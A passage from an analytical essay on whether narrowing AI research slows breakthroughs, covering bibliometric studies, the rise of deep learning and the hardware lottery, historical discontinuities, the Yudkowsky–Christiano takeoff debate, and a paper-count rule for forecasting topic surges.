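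The slowdown Rzhetsky and colleagues report comes from their model, since no real field took the bolder route for comparison. A separate analysis, *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*, supports their description of how scientists behave. It found that biomedical scientists publish discoveries about only a small part of the possible connections between compounds, genes and diseases, and that discoveries accumulate faster where the underlying facts were already close together in the citation network. Both studies bear more directly on concentration than the work on team size does, because they concern which topics a field studies. But they count ordinary findings, and a field could uncover links efficiently for decades without a breakthrough.

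Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested a related idea by running 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on complex modelling problems. They varied how efficiently news of good solutions could travel within each group, and groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. This agrees with Zollman's model, in which scientists who share everything settle on an answer too soon. The evidence of cause is unusually strong because the experimenters set the networks themselves, and the tasks resemble everyday machine learning. But the experiment did not vary the participants' range of methods, and it measured the quality of solutions in short contests rather than the emergence of new paradigms.

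### Computer science after its breakthroughs

The closest study within computing, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. It analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, using the main keywords from each abstract to calculate how unequally papers were spread over them. The Gini coefficient, which measures this inequality, barely changed until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Using different data and measures, Klinger and colleagues found that topic diversity in AI stopped growing in the same year, 2017.

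Researchers also moved into AI, the destination in 54% of 918,862 changes of subfield. Across 73,089 peer reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, which fits Chu and Evans's description of overloaded readers.

Lu and colleagues then tried to count the ideas in use. They treated a noun as a living idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. After each of three breakthroughs (the image network AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and large language models around 2022), the number of living ideas grew towards a higher ceiling. It later fell below that ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. For language models, they see an early downturn but say the period is too short for a firm claim.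 They conclude that a dominant paradigm uses up the variety of ideas from which its successor would have come.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study shows what happens after a breakthrough, but it doesn't examine whether the variety of ideas in one period is related to breakthroughs in the next. It covers only three breakthroughs, and the third counts against the argument, because language models took off five years after the narrowing began. Defenders could reply that language models extended the transformer and so drew on the variety of ideas that existed before the narrowing. That may be right, but then the list of breakthroughs needs a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a successor to an earlier breakthrough.

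The latest counts of ideas may also look low only because a noun that first appeared in 2025 can't yet have appeared in two consecutive years of data. And a noun can disappear because researchers rename something they still study.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study, in machine learning or elsewhere, that relates a field's topic diversity in one period to its breakthroughs in a later one. Lu and colleagues write that whether a growing field can deplete the diversity its next breakthrough needs "has not been measured". Wu and colleagues' inventory of disruption studies lists a 2026 paper by Likun Cao and Xintong Cai, *Decreasing disruption and increasing concentration of artificial intelligence*. The two trends in its title, observed in one field over the same years, would not show whether either caused the other.

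### What a direct test would need

A direct test would follow many fields over time and ask whether those that were more diverse at one date had more breakthroughs later. In its simplest form, the researcher estimates

B(i, t+k) = aᵢ + cₜ + β·D(i, t) + δ·ln N(i, t) + ρ·B(i, t) + error,

where B is the number of breakthroughs in field i, D its topic diversity, N its number of papers, and k a delay of perhaps five or ten years. The term aᵢ absorbs whatever is permanently different about a field, and cₜ whatever affects all fields in a given year. Including N separates narrowness from size, which Chu and Evans's data can't do. If β is positive, diversity tended to come before breakthroughs.

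The delay matters, and so does the term for recent breakthroughs, B(i, t). A field that has just had a breakthrough is likely to be both concentrated and in a lull, so without that term the lull would look like an effect of concentration. The term doesn't rule out the possibility that researchers crowd into a direction because they can tell that something is about to work. Ruling that out requires an outside event that changes a field's diversity for unrelated reasons, such as a funder closing a programme over a budget dispute. Deaths like those in the Azoulay study could also work if topic diversity rose afterwards, although a death changes other things about a subfield too.

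A study should not count breakthroughs using the same citations it uses to measure concentration. A dominant paper raises citation inequality and also moves the disruption scores of new papers that cite it towards 0, so the two measures would be correlated even if concentration did no harm. Expert lists of breakthroughs are better, although they take time to appear. In machine learning, a researcher could also count methods that most later systems adopted, or the first systems to pass a test that earlier systems had long failed. Measures based on text are a further check. For instance, *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) tracks when researchers begin to connect two concepts, though most new connections are not breakthroughs.

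Anyone who tries enough indices, delays and definitions of a topic will find a positive β. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a study of how to spot topics before they take off, tried 262 statistics and 1,320 pairs of them, then used a null model to check that such a wide search couldn't by itself have produced its main result. A test of diversity needs the same precaution, or a plan published before anyone sees the data. The study also found that the average disruption index of a topic's papers did no better than chance at predicting which topics would grow.

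The hardest problem in testing this is probably that breakthroughs are rare. If diverse fields average 2 per decade and concentrated ones 1.5, a researcher needs about 110 decades of data from each kind of field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The 241 subjects that Chu and Evans used would supply about 1,200 decades between 1960 and 2010, so the test is feasible for science as a whole. Machine learning has only a few decades of data. Splitting it into subfields such as vision, language and robotics adds cases, but these have mostly moved together since 2012, so they provide far fewer independent cases than their number suggests.

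Small experiments could partly make up for the shortage. Researchers could give many groups the same unsolved modelling problem and computing budget, and randomly assign each group to start from one family of methods or from several. Brackbill and Centola's competitions show that this design is practical. The experiment would show whether variety helps a group find a better method within weeks, but not what happens to an idea that needs ten years and new hardware before it works.

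## What the rise of deep learning shows about neglected approaches

Deep learning took decades, and a new kind of chip, to outperform rival methods. One case can't settle whether diverse fields make more breakthroughs than narrow ones, but this is the best-documented case in machine learning, and it shows what kept an unpopular idea alive and what finally made it work.

### From backwater to dominant paradigm

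Researchers took up neural networks in the late 1950s, lost interest when nobody could train networks with many layers, and returned to them after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that networks built by Yann LeCun at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and by 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of separating examples into categories. Publication counts in *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) show the same boom, decline and second boom.

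The training data and computing power that neural networks lacked came from people who weren't trying to improve them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, wanted a picture collection that covered every common kind of object. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Her dataset, ImageNet, came out in 2009 with 14 million labelled pictures. Nvidia, which made graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, released software called CUDA in 2006 that let programmers use the chips for other calculations. Few wanted it, and downloads fell for three years after 2009.

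To attract interest in ImageNet, Li turned part of it into an annual contest. Every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and a program got a picture wrong if its five best guesses did not include the right label.

| Year | Best entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
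| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, was the only deep network in the 2012 ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports an error of 15.3% for AlexNet, but the contest's official report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), shows that this version was trained on extra pictures. The next best team had an error of 26.2%. A trained person gets about 5% wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

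AlexNet's design was close to that of a network LeCun had described in 1998. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million parameters, while LeCun's network had 60,000. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs.

The size of AlexNet's improvement depends on the assumed trend. The lowest error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, so another year at that rate would have brought it to 23.4%. AlexNet's error rate was 7 points lower than that, which is about three years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also estimates three years for a linear trend, but four if errors shrink by a constant percentage each year and six if the reciprocal of the error rises steadily. All three estimates extrapolate from only two data points.

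The field then moved quickly to deep learning. Dotan and Milli report in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) that nearly all entries to the contest were deep networks by 2014. Deep learning's share of computer science papers on arXiv rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, according to *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018).

### The hardware lottery

Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does calculations mostly in order, while a GPU does hundreds at once because it was built to draw many parts of a picture at the same time. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes how researchers in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

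Hooker defines a hardware lottery as a case in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She uses the term "lost decades" for the time between the invention of deep learning's main methods and their success, and treats the arrival of suitable chips as a fluke.

The available chips can delay the adoption of a good idea or cause a worse one to be adopted instead. The history of neural networks is good evidence of delay. Showing that a worse idea was adopted would require knowing how well the alternatives would have performed on chips designed for them, which Hooker concedes is hard to model.

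In 2012, the available chips happened to suit neural networks, but manufacturers now design chips for them. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip design, an idea that needs operations these chips weren't designed for has at best a small chance of success. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps, could lose out to ordinary language models for this reason. That example is debatable, since text diffusion systems are usually transformers too and use much the same arithmetic.

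The hardware lottery therefore affects some neglected approaches more than others. An approach that relies on multiplying large grids of numbers starts with far better hardware than neural networks had in 2000, while chips have become steadily less suited to spiking networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. Hardly anyone did this for neural networks, which ran on chips already sold to gamers.

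### Researchers who kept to their old topics

Most people publishing in machine learning when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had built their careers on other methods. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied 5,359 researchers who had at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. They tracked these researchers' papers at the two conferences each year until 2022, and treated 2013 as the first year of the deep learning paradigm.

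Bao and colleagues measured persistence by using text embeddings to score, from 0 to 100, how similar the titles and abstracts of each researcher's new papers were to those of their earlier ones. Because a small set of papers tends to look unlike a large one, they compared equal numbers of papers, sampling the larger set at random 1,000 times. The average score was 41. The score reflects methods as well as subjects, so a researcher who began using neural networks on an old problem counts as having changed direction.

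The measure of impact was a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year. The statistical model compared each researcher with themselves in other years, and adjusted for the calendar year, their recent results and their co-authors.

Before 2013, persistence in the same topics had no clear connection with citation rank. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence went with a rank 1.77 percentile points lower. This difference was close to zero until 2015 and reached about 2.8 points by 2022. The declining popularity of old topics accounts for about a fifth of the difference. Researchers also published about 0.28 more papers a year for every ten points of persistence.

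The effect on citations is small. The full model explains about 3% of the variation in citation rank, and persistence alone explains 0.4%. The equivalent model for the number of papers explains about 69%, but much of that is because people who publish more papers in a year nearly always have more co-authors that year.

The citation penalty also disappears in some checks. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had looked similar before 2013, the more persistent ones ranked only about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave each person a single label for the whole decade, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

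The penalty also depends on what one assumes about researchers who left. The number from the group who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The penalty vanishes if those who left had no impact afterwards, and grows slightly if they carried on at their earlier level. Bao and colleagues reasonably prefer the second assumption, since other researchers kept citing the leavers' older papers.

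The link between persistence and output may be partly an artefact of how persistence is measured. When a researcher publishes one new paper in a year, the comparison is between single papers, which are seldom very alike. When five papers are compared with five, the differences probably average out, which would make prolific researchers look more persistent. With a topic model, which needs no such matching, a one-standard-deviation rise in persistence was associated with about 0.08 more papers a year, compared with roughly 0.4 in the main analysis. The citation penalty barely changed.

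Bao and colleagues write that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly, but this was mainly true of prolific ones. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 more points of persistence, while ten more percentile points of citation rank were associated with only 0.15. People in larger or longer-established teams also moved less. Bao and colleagues compare this with Azoulay's finding that outsiders enter a subfield after its star researcher dies, though in this case the established researchers were still working.

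The study measures persistence as closeness to a researcher's own past work, not to the old paradigm, so someone who, like Hinton, had worked on neural networks all along would count as persistent. Researchers whose earlier papers were already close to deep learning published more after 2013 and were, if anything, slightly more persistent than others. The average penalty for persistence is therefore weak evidence of how people fare when they stick with an unpopular idea that later succeeds.

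In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR as a venue for deep learning. Bao and colleagues took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and compared how often ICLR's topics appeared at ICML and NeurIPS in the same year. The differences in frequency shrank over the next decade, and the 50 topics most specific to ICLR became more common at the two older conferences. Reviewers may have favoured such papers, or authors may have sent similar work to all three.

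Papers at the three most prestigious machine learning conferences became more alike, while those published elsewhere drifted further from ICLR's. Reviewers at the three conferences therefore probably now judge a new, unpopular idea by much the same standards.

### Whether the breakthrough needed a diverse field

In computer vision, the winning method clearly came from a neglected approach. In the year AlexNet won, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In machine learning, though, neural networks had a small but secure place, and ICML and NeurIPS had published much of the research that deep learning built on. Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers (1.2%) submitted to the first ICLR, but they accounted for 65.7% of its submissions.

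A few dozen well-placed people may thus have been enough to keep the idea going. This fits the example of 100 researchers and two approaches, in which the first people to work on the long shot add the most. It is weaker evidence for spreading a field evenly over many approaches.

The rise of deep learning did not depend entirely on Hinton's group. Between May 2011 and September 2012, a Swiss team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber won four computer vision contests with deep networks. Even without AlexNet, a deep network would probably have won ImageNet within a few years.

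The variety that mattered most lay partly outside machine learning methods. The breakthrough combined an old algorithm, a dataset from a researcher who was hardly thinking about neural networks, and chips made for video games. That supports the argument that new ideas come from unusual combinations, but a diversity index built from machine learning papers would capture little of this variety. The balance and Rao-Stirling indices that Klinger and colleagues calculated rose steeply only after 2012, too late to predict the breakthrough. Weitzman's index grew earlier, but its smooth rise would not have pointed anyone to neural networks.

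People who think focus produces breakthroughs can cite the ImageNet contest as evidence. Schmidhuber's wins made little impression, while AlexNet's persuaded the field, and Dotan and Milli attribute much of the difference to ImageNet's size. ImageNet's main predecessor had 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures. A shared test as large as ImageNet quickly convinced researchers of the value of an unpopular method, which its supporters had failed to do for years. The many researchers who then took up the method cut the error rate from 16.4% to 2.25% in five years.

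Dotan and Milli doubt that the contest showed deep learning to be better overall. It rewarded accuracy where data and computing power were plentiful, which is where neural networks do best. Other methods often did better with little data or on problems that required causal or logical reasoning. They think the field adopted a new standard of success along with the new method. The computing power used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterward.

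This fairly describes what happened after 2012, but it is less convincing about the contest itself. The organisers set the rules when nobody was entering deep networks, and the losing teams had the same training images.

The sceptics of the 1990s and 2000s also had reasonable grounds for doubt. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s, so the poor results were real. The sceptics' mistake was to conclude that the method could not work, when the evidence showed only that it did not work at that size. This is hard to avoid, because supporters of a bad idea can always say that it needs more data and faster computers.

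### Approaches that stayed neglected

People tell the story of AlexNet because it ended well. Researchers with other unpopular ideas were just as stubborn in the same years, and their ideas are still unpopular. Anyone who uses deep learning as evidence that neglected approaches pay off has to count these as well:

- **Neuromorphic computing**, which uses chips that imitate the brain's neurons. Engineers have built many of these chips to run spiking networks.
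- **Analog and optical computing**, which calculate with continuous electrical signals or with light.
- **Symbolic AI**, whose share of AI papers on arXiv fell as deep learning spread.
- **Probabilistic models of human learning**, the specialty of Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT. He told an interviewer in 2017 that he hoped his work would repeat backpropagation's late success, but that "it might take another couple decades".

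Hooker lists the two hardware approaches among those that the present lottery holds back. She also lists capsule networks, which keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Hinton proposed them in 2017, and they did not take off even though he had been right about an earlier neglected idea.

Leaving out the failures makes it easy to confuse the chance that a breakthrough came from a neglected approach with the chance that a neglected approach will produce a breakthrough. Suppose a field has 40 neglected approaches, each with a 5% chance of producing a breakthrough within ten years, and three popular ones with a 30% chance each. The expected number of breakthroughs is 2 from the neglected approaches and 0.9 from the popular ones, so about 70% of breakthroughs would come from neglected work, even though each popular approach is six times as likely to succeed. A history of breakthroughs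 can at best be used to estimate the 70%, because estimating the 5% requires counting the failures too.

How many ideas count as failures also depends on when one checks. Someone who listed the promising ideas of 1990 and checked on them in 2005 would have put neural networks among the failures. Some of today's neglected approaches may likewise need a dataset or chip that doesn't exist yet, while others are worse, and both kinds currently produce much the same results.

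A fairer count of how often neglected approaches succeed would list every method that had only a few papers at an old conference, such as NeurIPS in 2000, and follow each one for 25 years. It would still miss ideas that were never published because reviewers rejected them.

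## Forecasting sudden jumps from neglected approaches

Even if someone counted how often neglected approaches succeed, a forecaster would still need to know how large a jump to expect from a success and how much warning there would be. People who have thought hard about the future of AI disagree widely on both.

### A hidden core or a crowded race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, expects a large jump with little warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a long online argument, he disputes the assumption that nearly identical technologies have nearly identical effects. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but less than 10% of the effect on the world. His clearest example is the nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each split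 causes an average of 0.999 new splits, and grows if each causes 1.001. Over 10,000 rounds, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to nothing in the first pile and become about 22 million in the second, though the two designs are almost identical. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds a version of this view that doesn't need self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million copies of roughly the same unit. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, so it can't be very complicated, yet it enabled people to invent farming and rockets. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes guesses that AI built on such a core will arrive in 5 to 25 years and that training it may take only one gaming GPU. He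 thinks that once the method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work would bring superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He estimates that the method would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less.

He attributes the lack of warning to the dominance of language models, which were useful early because they imitate human text. A method that learns from scratch looks useless until it can do something language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. By the time it gets attention, it has made most of its progress. If he is right, rival methods will go unnoticed for longer when the dominant method is better.

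Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects plenty of warning before extremely powerful AI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then half that amount would have paid for a hugely profitable one six months earlier. As a test of his view, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

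In the 2021 exchange, Christiano also argued that things are easier to improve when people haven't spent much on them. He suspected that the leap in Go programs around 2016 would look ordinary on a chart of playing strength against research spending, because the work had passed from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind, though he said he didn't know that history in detail. He thought AI in general would be different because companies would spend until they ran short of skilled people. On the jump from chimpanzees to humans, he said that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas engineers will select for usefulness at every step. Yudkowsky replied that this explains away the best example of a jump without giving any reason to expect smooth progress.

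Christiano's principle is about neglected goals, while the worry about narrow research is about neglected approaches. An approach can be neglected even when many teams are pursuing its goal, as in 2012, when many teams were working on image recognition but few used deep networks. In such cases a new approach has to beat well-refined methods, so its first win is likely to be modest, as AlexNet's was. A neglected goal has no such methods to beat, so by this reasoning the biggest jumps should come in abilities that hardly anyone was trying to improve, such as GPT-3's arithmetic.

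The two men recorded forecasts for one event that has since been decided. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's announcement that an experimental language model reached gold level on the 2025 problems, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet. Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, so it should move the odds between their views by at least 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is a mild shift. The model was a heavily funded language model, so the result shows that mainstream research progressed faster than Christiano expected,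 but it doesn't support the idea of a hidden core.

Some of Byrnes's supporting claims have held up less well. He expected language models to remain research tools comparable to a search engine, which is hard to reconcile with the minimum spanning tree algorithm, whose main ideas came from an AI system. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers with a $1 million prize, as a problem that might remain unsolved after billions of dollars of spending and still have an elegant answer. A proof was found with AI in November 2026. These results aren't evidence against the existence of a better learning algorithm, but they make it more likely that AI systems will help find one. The search would then depend less on how many people believe in it.

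### Jumps in past technologies

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020, provides the fullest evidence on how rare they are. The researchers collected 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives, and measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump clear if, in their judgement, it lay well outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

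| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Clear, 10 years or more | Clear, 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last column. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, which is about a 1% chance per decade. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Neither AlexNet nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 produced a jump of even ten years.

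These figures support Christiano, but measuring jumps in years of previous progress makes fast fields look smooth. A ten-year jump is a doubling in a field where performance doubles every ten years, but a million-fold gain in one where it doubles every six months. A fast field could therefore have very disruptive surprises that fall far short of a ten-year jump. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, counts as a jump of about 400 years if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years on the accelerating curve that fits warship sizes better.

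*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, and few of them resemble a neglected idea that eventually succeeded. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought building such a large ship was a good idea. The Paris Gun of the First World War sacrificed accuracy and payload to fire shells 25 miles up and frighten a city. These jumps came from unusual decisions about money and priorities.

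Several other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years before they could cross the Atlantic, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed for the crossing jumped roughly fourfold. The first intercontinental missile caused another jump in 1957. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the second jump, since a ballistic missile must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean. A forecaster can apply this to AI by measuring how fast a method improves before it becomes useful.

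Only two of the ten cases depended on a major change in basic science. Explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. By the time people understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 dollars. The other case is a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists took the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts near that limit, and a year later another material did so above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 a year. This is the closest of the ten cases to what critics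 of concentration fear, because an accepted theory had given the field a reason not to look for such materials.

### Rarer ideas, bigger surprises

When research is concentrated, fewer people explore alternatives, so new ideas probably come less often. But a concentrated field also has data centres and trained engineers that it can immediately use to develop a new idea. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They would not have to repeat that work for the next idea.

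Suppose a method succeeds in a $10,000 experiment, and the largest training runs cost 10,000 times as much, or $100 million. That difference is about 13 doublings. After 2012, the computing power behind leading results doubled every three and a half months, so an increase of that size took the field almost four years. A company that already owns the hardware could make the same increase in one training run.

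Whether this shows up as a jump depends on how computing power moves between methods. In the next example, method A is the established method, and its error rate falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase in computing power. Method B starts with a higher error rate, but that rate falls by a fifth for the same increase.

| Units of computing power | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
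| 100 | 32.4% | 38.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 24.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 21.3% | 15.7% |

In tests with up to 100 units, B has a higher error rate than A. If B's supporters scale it up alongside A, the two have the same error rate at about 2,800 units, after which the best available error rate falls faster, without a sudden drop. Christiano expects crossovers to look like this. But if a company already runs A at a million units and scales B straight to that size, the error rate drops from 21.3% to 15.7%. A would need almost three more tenfold increases in units to match that.

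Companies may not switch to a new approach in one step. An Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that they won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. When progress stalls, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and scaling would resume from where it left off. The new method would then continue the trend. The essay doesn't consider that a narrow field would have fewer proposals to try. A weak early version of a new method might also improve language models before it could replace them, which would spread out the gain. The new method would also need chips that suit it.

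In Byrnes's scenario, by contrast, a method that trains on one gaming GPU gains nothing at first from a giant data centre. The chips would matter afterwards, because he expects the world to have enough of them by then to run hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level system. Investment in language models would then make the jump larger, even though it did nothing to cause it.

If breakthroughs arrive at random, r times a year on average, and each adds an amount s to what AI can do, the average gain over T years is rsT and the variance is rs²T. If concentrating research on fewer approaches halves r and doubles s, the average gain stays the same but the variance doubles. A narrow field could therefore advance as fast as a broad one in the long run and still be harder to forecast.

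### The chance of a breakthrough within five years

Suppose a field has 20 neglected approaches, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a breakthrough in any year. The chance that all 20 fail for five years is 0.995^100, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 39%. If narrowing the field's focus halves each approach's chance, the figure falls to about 22%.

| Assumptions | Chance of at least one in five years |
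|---|---|
| 20 approaches, 0.5% a year each | 39% |
| 20 approaches, 0.25% a year each | 22% |
| 10 approaches, 0.5% a year each | 22% |
| 40 approaches, 0.5% a year each | 63% |
| 20 approaches, either 0.1% or 0.9% a year, with even odds | 35% |

All these inputs are invented, so the example shows only how the forecast depends on them. If a forecaster counts two versions of each approach separately but keeps the 0.5% rate, the forecast rises from 39% to 63% with no new evidence. The last row is the most realistic because it accounts for not knowing whether the true rate is high or low. In that case, after five years without a breakthrough, the low rate seems more likely, and the chance of a breakthrough in the next five years drops from 35% to 25%.

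Estimating the rate would require the kind of list described earlier, with every minor method from some past year and what became of it. The list would have to be long, because a rate of 0.5% a year means an average of one success per 200 years of work on an approach. To reliably tell that rate from half of it, a researcher would need about 9,000 years of work on approaches in narrow fields and as many in broad ones, or some 360 approaches of each kind followed for 25 years. The researcher would also need to know how an approach's chances depend on the number of people working on it, and whether approaches tend to fail together.

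Even then, the result would be a forecast of ideas rather than capability jumps. The diffusion idea took five years to produce a jump, as did the transformer, if ChatGPT counts as its jump. If that delay is typical, most jumps in the next five years will come from ideas already published. The delay may be shorter now that the hardware exists and AI agents can do much of the tinkering. Forecasters may still do better by sorting through known but unpopular ideas than by guessing when new ones will arrive.

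### An early warning from paper counts

Khanbayov and Kurban tried to build such a sorting rule from publication records. They looked at five topics that had taken off: transformers, diffusion models, large language models and two techniques for rebuilding 3D scenes from photographs. Each topic surged one to three years after it first appeared in any number. Their rule flags a topic as about to surge if it meets four criteria:

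1. It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
2. Its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They fixed these thresholds using data up to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. A topic counted as having surged if, in any year from 2023 to 2025, it had at least three times as many papers as in 2022.

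| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The rule flagged 19 of the 30 topics that surged. Of the topics it flagged, 27% surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics and 7% of those it did not flag. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the false alarms, such as federated learning (training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place), had been growing fast in 2022 and then slowed down. The misses included interpretability, the study of how models work inside, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to meet the first criterion.

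The flags improve forecasts only slightly, even though sudden jumps are twice as common among flagged topics as among topics overall. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Giving every topic the base rate of 13.5% scores 0.116. Giving flagged topics 27% and the rest 7% scores 0.108, which is only 7% lower. That is a best case, because those percentages were calculated from the same outcomes they are used to forecast.

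The test was also easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds on early data, but they acknowledge tuning the criteria on topics that surged during the test period, including language models and diffusion models. The five conferences also grew, from 8,733 accepted papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. A topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold, so a topic needed only a 32% larger share to triple its count. Khanbayov and Kurban compare the rule only with the base rate, which does not show whether it beats a simpler method, such as picking the fastest-growing topics.

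A deeper problem for forecasting capability jumps is that the surge in papers came after the jumps. GPT-3 and the first diffusion models to make good images both date from 2020, two or three years before the papers on them surged. A rule based on paper counts mostly detects researchers moving into an area after it has succeeded. It misses the most neglected approaches because it flags only topics with at least five papers spread over three conferences, and the test excluded topics with fewer than ten papers in 2022.

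Applied to the 2025 data, the rule flags 126 topics. Those that Khanbayov and Kurban single out for 2026 to 2028 include:

- reasoning, meaning models that compute for longer before they answer
- multimodal language models, which also handle images or sound
- agents
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers
- world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action
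- state space models
- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network

The next table adds the number of papers each would need in its best year to count as a surge under their own definition.

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Needed for a surge | Their expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 648 | possibly 500 or more a year by 2026–27 |
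| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 300 | possibly 300–500 a year by 2027 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 291 | a top-ten topic by 2026 |
| Multimodal language models | 12 | 67 | 201 | no figure |
| Agents | 12 | 51 | 153 | a surge in 2026–27 |
| State space models | 11 | 42 | 126 | a surge by 2026–27 if they do well on long and mixed inputs |
| World models | 10 | 40 | 120 | a surge in 2025–26 |

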